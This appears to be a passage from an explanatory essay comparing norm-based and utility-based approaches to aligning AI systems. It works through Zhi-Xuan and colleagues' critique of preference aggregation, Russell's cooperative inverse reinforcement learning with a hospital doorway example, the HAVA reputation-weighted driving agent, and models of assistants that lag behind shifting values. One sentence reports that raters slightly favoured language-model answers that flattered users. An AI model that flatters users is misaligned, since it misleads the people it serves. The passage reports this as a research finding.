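Even if engineers could express and learn norms and utilities equally well, they would still have to decide which to align the machine with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human preferences are evidence of what matters but shouldn't be the target, because they come from people's values, norms and reasons. They add that preferences change over time, vary with context, and adapt to bad circumstances, so that people may come to want only what they can get.

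One proposal is that an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to be certain what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, respects the user's values as they develop, and won't harm other people on the user's behalf.

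A standard for a hospital robot might require it to give way at doors unless it is carrying urgent medicine, never to make a wheelchair user reverse, and to ask before entering a room. Patients, porters and managers could discuss these rules much more easily than they could discuss the weights in a utility function or agree on how to add up everyone's preferences.

Adding up preferences has a respectable argument behind it. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if every person and the machine satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

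U = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + … + *w*ₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's preferences often violate the axioms, because someone may neither prefer one of two options nor find them equal. The theorem also doesn't say how to compare one person's utility with another's. In practice, when ratings are added up, the majority can outweigh the people who know most about a harm. If most raters don't notice that a remark demeans a minority, a system trained on the average will repeat it.

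They also argue that current training already relies on norms more than its terminology suggests. Raters who compare two answers from a language model usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, not which they would personally enjoy, so their ratings are data about a standard. However, raters in research on sycophancy slightly favoured answers that flattered the user, which suggests that people's own tastes can affect their ratings even when they are asked to apply a standard.

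Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider reward functions reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Merging into traffic is arguably a task of this kind, which would explain why the courtesy term works well there.

### The case for utility

Stuart Russell gives the best-known statement of the opposing view in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016, models this as a two-player game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person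 knows what it is, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch and ask.

The doorway example shows why uncertainty is useful. Waiting costs the robot 5 points, and going first costs it 8*w*, where *w* is the weight on the other person's delay. Suppose the robot thinks that *w* is equally likely to be 0.2, for someone in no hurry, or 1, for someone who is late. Asking her costs 1 point. (The new figures are invented too.)

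| What the robot does | Cost if *w* = 0.2 | Cost if *w* = 1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first | 1.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Waits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks, then does what is better | 2.6 | 6 | **4.3** |

Asking is the best choice because the answer might change what the robot does, so the robot doesn't need a norm of asking. If it were already sure that *w* was 1, it would wait without asking, since a question would only waste her time. A rule such as "always give way at doors" doesn't include this distinction unless someone writes it in. The calculation assumes that people answer honestly, but someone who is shy or in awe of the robot may say "go ahead" when she minds.

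A utility function also lets a robot choose what to do in situations that no norm covers. If a fire alarm goes off while two people and a robot are at a door, the robot can compare the delays and dangers of each option, even if the building has no custom about robots and alarms. It may choose poorly if its estimates are poor, but a robot with only a list of norms has no way to compare the options.

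Another argument for utility is that it can be used to criticise norms. In the hospital where staff walk straight at cleaners, a robot that adds up everyone's delay and discomfort will find that the custom harms the cleaners more than it helps anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that many social norms are oppressive, so they want machines to answer to standards that people would fairly agree on, rather than whatever a group happens to enforce.

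A learned utility function doesn't automatically supply this criticism, however. If the program learned its weights by watching the same staff, it would give a cleaner's time a very low weight. The criticism comes from the decision to count everybody's time equally, and that decision is itself a norm. The norm-based approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has a similar difficulty. When no actual agreement exists, they allow designers to use standards that people would agree on, and someone then has to decide what the cleaners and the surgeons would have said.

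The case for norms is stronger for duties that people want to be able to check, and for deciding whose interests count. Utility functions have the stronger case when a standard leaves many small judgements open, such as how long to wait or whether to ask. A hospital could adopt the standard "don't delay people unreasonably" for its robots and still need a cost function to work out what delay is unreasonable at a particular door.

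### A car with a reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) applies this division of labour to a learning agent. Safety and legal norms are explicit rules that the agent can't break, because the program replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Social norms come from data, and the agent can break them but is penalised for doing so.

The price works through a "reputation" between 0 and 1, which falls when the agent breaks a norm and recovers while it behaves. If the agent's reputation is *w* and it earns a reward *r*, it receives

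*w* × *r* if *r* is positive, or (2 − *w*) × *r* if *r* is negative

An agent with a perfect reputation gets the normal reward, while one with a reputation of zero gets nothing for success and double the penalty for failure. The program adds the reputation to the state, so the agent has some memory of how it has behaved.

Whether the agent follows a norm depends heavily on how quickly it is forgiven for breaking it. In a small grid world with a norm against walking on the lawn, going round the lawn earned 67 points. Walking straight across earned 86 when reputation took four steps to recover, so the agent would break the norm, but it earned −8 when recovery took nine steps.

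Varys and colleagues then trained a simulated car to cross a busy junction as fast as possible. The explicit rules covered the speed limit, safe driving and priority at the junction. The car learned the social norms from the simulated paths of human drivers. Here, those norms were how sharply people speed up and slow down. The researchers compared the full method with versions that had only one kind of norm.

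| Driver | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 21.7 to 22.5 seconds | Stopped for a vehicle with priority |
| HAVA | About 22.5 seconds | Waited about as long as the humans |
| Explicit rules only | About 15 seconds | Accelerated abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | About 16 seconds | Sped up like a human, then crossed without giving way |

The car with only explicit rules drove legally but aggressively. The car with only learned norms drove smoothly but ignored another vehicle's priority when this saved time, because that norm wasn't ranked above gentle acceleration. HAVA's speed differed from the human range by 0.8 km/h on average, and the difference between its driving and human driving was not statistically significant.

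The comparison with learned norms alone is a little unfair, since the researchers had switched off the simulator's safety rules and crash detection for that car. They also tried three recovery speeds for HAVA, and only the slowest, 45 steps, produced humanlike driving. With the other two, the car crossed in about 20 seconds. The "human" drivers were computer models, so the experiment shows that HAVA can imitate a given style of driving, but not that real drivers would find it considerate. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that HAVA can't distinguish sociable behaviour from antisocial behaviour that is legal and appears in the data. If enough of the recorded drivers had cut in, HAVA would have learned to cut in without losing any reputation.

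### When norms and values drift apart

Norms and values both change, so a machine aligned with either can fall behind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant continually estimates its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate, which is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile, social conditions shift and reward different values.

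If conditions shift at a steady pace and everyone responds alike, their equations imply that people's values trail behind by

1 + *α*/*λ*

times as much as they would without assistants. Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* is the speed at which it updates its estimate. With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.1, for example, people lag three times as far behind. An assistant that follows its user's values closely but updates slowly therefore holds the user back. The model assumes that each set of conditions has one best set of values, which is a large simplification, and it hasn't been fitted to data on real users. But a robot that goes on enforcing last year's custom at the doorway could hold back a building in the same way.

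Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose managing norms and values together. They consider a group of people and their software agents to be in equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that everyone can act on both. When norms and values conflict, either the organisation revises its norms or the members reconsider their values. For instance, the organisation should change a rule that still requires masks after a pandemic has ended.

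To do this, an organisation would have to measure the mismatch. Counting violations isn't enough, because people may comply with a norm out of fear of punishment. The norms Bicchieri describes that nobody privately likes would appear to have support if only violations were counted. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest also tracking complaints, emotional reactions and loss of trust, and looking for tipping points at which people suddenly abandon a norm or come to accept it as their own. They present this as a research agenda with six challenges and report no experiments.

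An organisation could also reach equilibrium by changing its members' values when it should change its norms. If cleaners came to believe that they ought to jump out of everyone's way, the hospital's norms and its members' values would agree, and the measured mismatch would fall to zero. Ajmeri and colleagues note that some disobedience can be desirable, and they want the people affected to help revise norms through fair procedures. A robot in that hospital would need to report the cleaners' complaints to whoever sets its standard, and follow a standard that doesn't treat their silence as consent.
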